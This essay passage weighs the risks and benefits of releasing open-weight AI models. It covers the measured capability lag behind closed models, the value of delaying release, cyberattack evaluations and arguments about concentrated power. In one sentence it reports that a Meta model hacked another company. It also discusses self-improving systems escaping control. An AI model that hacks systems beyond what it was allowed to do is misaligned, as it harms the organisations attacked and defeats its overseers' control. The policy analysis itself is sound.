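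Exempting open models from a review before release is odd, since nobody can withdraw them afterwards. The exemption matters less while open models are less capable than closed ones that the government has already examined, but it would matter a great deal if an open model became the most capable.

### How far behind are open models?

On 3 December 2026, the best open language model was about three months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared them on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. The best open model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by 3 December Claude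 Fable 5.2 led with 368.

The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows daily until somebody publishes a better open model, so any single figure depends partly on the date of measurement.

The gap between open and closed models also depends on the ability being measured, which is why Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warned against treating it as one number. The research group Epoch AI lists several of its measurements in *Open-weight models*. On hacking, Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven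 months older.

| Ability | Date (2026) | Lag of the best open models | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | May | 4 months on average since January | Epoch AI |
| General | December | 3 months | Raschka |
| Hacking | July | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | October | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | September | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

The furniture result suggests that open models are further behind in understanding images than in general ability. But the evidence is weak, because the test used 60 photographs of only three pieces of furniture.

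Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on 3 December 2026, although some people had expected the gap to have closed by then. In June, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on one popular index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. He did not quite believe this result, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months.

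Even if open models stay the same distance behind closed ones, the danger they pose can grow because they keep improving. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap in hacking ability had broadly held by December, but that an open model had matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. The June model came after some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

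All these comparisons start from the day a closed model reached the public. Companies may have had equally good models in private before then, as Raschka notes, so open models could be further behind the best existing AI than these comparisons show.

#### American and Chinese models

Chinese companies publish the strongest open language models. According to Lambert, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one without Muse Spark Open and Beam, both released in October 2026. He thought the October releases had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese models. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, and two days later it had overtaken Muse Spark Open to lead the American open models on Raschka's index. Its score of 323 points put it about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

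Meta would therefore have averted little by keeping Muse Spark Open private. Lambert ranks it behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which Chinese companies had released by 18 August. (These are rankings of general ability, and a model can be unusually good at one dangerous subject.)

The case for withholding is stronger for Muse Wonder because it is much closer to the closed frontier. It came out in October, so if open models stay three to four months behind, one should match it in January or February 2027, or sooner if Meta's rivals had already reached its level when it was released.

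A model's country of origin affects the benefits of releasing its weights more than the harms, because criminals presumably care less than legitimate users where a model comes from. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and quality. An American company can therefore do some good by releasing a model no better than Kimi K3, since customers who avoid Chinese models can use it.

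#### Image and video generators

These measurements cover language models. The comparison for generators is rougher, and the Internet Watch Foundation estimated a lag of several months. China became a leading source of open video generators while the big American companies kept theirs private, but Alibaba has since moved to a hosted service with Wan 2.5. If other Chinese companies do the same with their newest generators, a Western company that withholds its weights will protect people for longer.

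Open models' lag in overall quality matters less for fake intimate pictures than for hacking, because even old open image generators can make believable fakes. The lag that matters is the time until an open generator can do something new and harmful, or make an existing abuse much easier.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model's weights would cause 100 additional harms a month, and that another company will publish a comparable open model in three months. After that, releasing the first model would add no further harm, because anyone who wants to do harm can use the other one. Withholding therefore prevents at most 100 × 3 = 300 harms. If the comparable model is already out, withholding prevents none.

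The real number would probably be lower than the product. People take time to adapt a new model, so less harm would occur in the first months than in later ones, and some abusers would use a hosted service or an older open model instead.

Withholding could also avert more harm than it would with a fixed three-month gap, if the other company's plans depend on what the first one does. Zuckerberg suspected that some companies publish their models only to compete with Meta. If so, Meta could lengthen the gap by withholding its own.

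Delay prevents more harm when defenders use the extra time. Suppose the model can also find 400 existing security holes in important software. As soon as attackers could download a model this good, they would exploit each unfixed hole once, in addition to causing the 100 harms a month. Defenders with early access fix 50 holes a month.

| Months until a comparable open model | Monthly harms averted, at most | Attacks prevented by fixing holes first | Total, at most |
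|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 300 | 150 | 450 |
| 6 | 600 | 300 | 900 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 400 | 1,600 |

The third column stops growing after eight months because defenders have finished fixing holes by then. It includes only the holes they fix before attackers get the model, since they would keep fixing holes after an open release too. AISI values the gap for the same reason and describes it as preparation time.

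For a generator of fake intimate videos, the third column would be zero. A delay of a few months would also do little to prepare for a biological attack if the defence is a new vaccine or a new law. But such an attack could do so much harm that even a short delay is valuable. If opening a model added a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of an attack that kills a million people, a six-month delay would avert up to 600 deaths on average.

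The benefits of openness, like the risks, are smaller when others release comparable models. If a comparable open model is three months away, researchers and small companies lose at most three months' use of one. People who favour release often point out that somebody else will publish a similar model anyway, but this weakens the case for publishing as well as the case for withholding. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh the benefits of openness.

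### Does wide access protect people?

Zuckerberg thinks spreading powerful AI widely makes people safer overall. In the Meta essay of August 2026, he imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer and wins in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had such a lawyer, he argues, courts would be fairer than they are today. He thinks computer security works the same way, and he told Patel something similar in 2024.

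His main evidence is that open-source software has proven more secure because more people can look for holes in it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in favour of open weights, points out that such software now supports most of the internet and that the US military uses it. The comparison with model weights is imperfect because people install security updates to protect themselves, while a criminal has no reason to replace a downloaded model with a safer version.

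Some direct evidence also comes from Hugging Face, which used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told the site that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, called this overstated, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

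An experiment with the Firefox browser supports Papadatos. Software makers sometimes publish a security fix before users receive the update, which shows attackers where the hole is. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A browser maker could respond by shipping its updates sooner, perhaps with the same model's help, but that is much harder for a hospital with old equipment.

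Elizabeth Seger and colleagues warned in 2023 that open models could help people attack critical infrastructure, run email scams and spread disinformation. Kapoor and colleagues objected that the part about cyberattacks gave no evidence that open models would add to the existing risk. That criticism was fair in early 2024, but the Firefox result now supplies some of the missing evidence. The result measures what an open model can do, though, not how often criminals do it.

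In October 2026, researchers disclosed so many critical security holes that people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. His best guess was that the disclosures had brought more people and money into fixing the internet, and he took reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system was working. A surge in disclosures is ambiguous, because defenders can fix the holes that researchers disclose, but attackers learn about them too.

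Zuckerberg's comparison with lawyers works best when both sides can use the same tool against each other. Having her own video generator doesn't make a woman safer from fake videos of herself, and a superintelligent biologist in every home wouldn't stop a virus that spreads faster than factories can make a vaccine. Zuckerberg partly accepts this. For biological risks, he wants governments to approve new treatments faster and to control physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge.

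Even his argument about hacking depends partly on withholding. He writes that defenders will have more computing power than attackers and sometimes "more advanced models as well", but they can have better models only while somebody keeps the best ones from the public. He also writes that the US government should potentially get "some period of advantage" with advanced systems.

### Is concentrated power the greater danger?

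Zuckerberg's other argument would hold even if open models did some harm. He thinks people and institutions keep one another in check when they have similar abilities, and that a single company or government with far better AI than everyone else would escape those checks.

Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to check people who misuse open models. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would probably repurpose models like Llama. That is a good objection to relying on large actors, but a weaker reason for Meta to withhold a model now, because those states can download Chinese ones.

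Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open models matter, but told Chan and Ortutay that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the AI were fully open. Several independent developers would spread power better than a single developer that publishes its models, because that developer could stop publishing at any time.

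A three-month delay changes the balance of power only slightly if everyone improves at a similar pace, but it could change it a great deal if the leading system can improve itself. Zuckerberg writes in his essay that a self-improving system could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and end up with more than everyone else combined. A lead of a few months might then become permanent. Publishing an older model would not prevent this, and even if the best model were published, other people would need enough computing power to use it.

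Platformer criticised Zuckerberg for treating AI safety as a question of who has power over AI systems instead of whether anyone can control them. Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, made a similar objection after one of Meta's models hacked another company. He asked why Meta thought that "they — or anyone" could control something far smarter and faster than people. His objection applies equally to a model kept on Meta's own servers. He wants governments to help pause advanced AI development, which goes well beyond keeping weights private.

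Zuckerberg's best reply is that no such pause is in effect. As long as companies keep building these systems, he would rather have many that compete than one that nobody can check. Aguirre could answer that systems beyond human control might compete without protecting people, and that nobody can shut down every copy of such a system once its weights are public.
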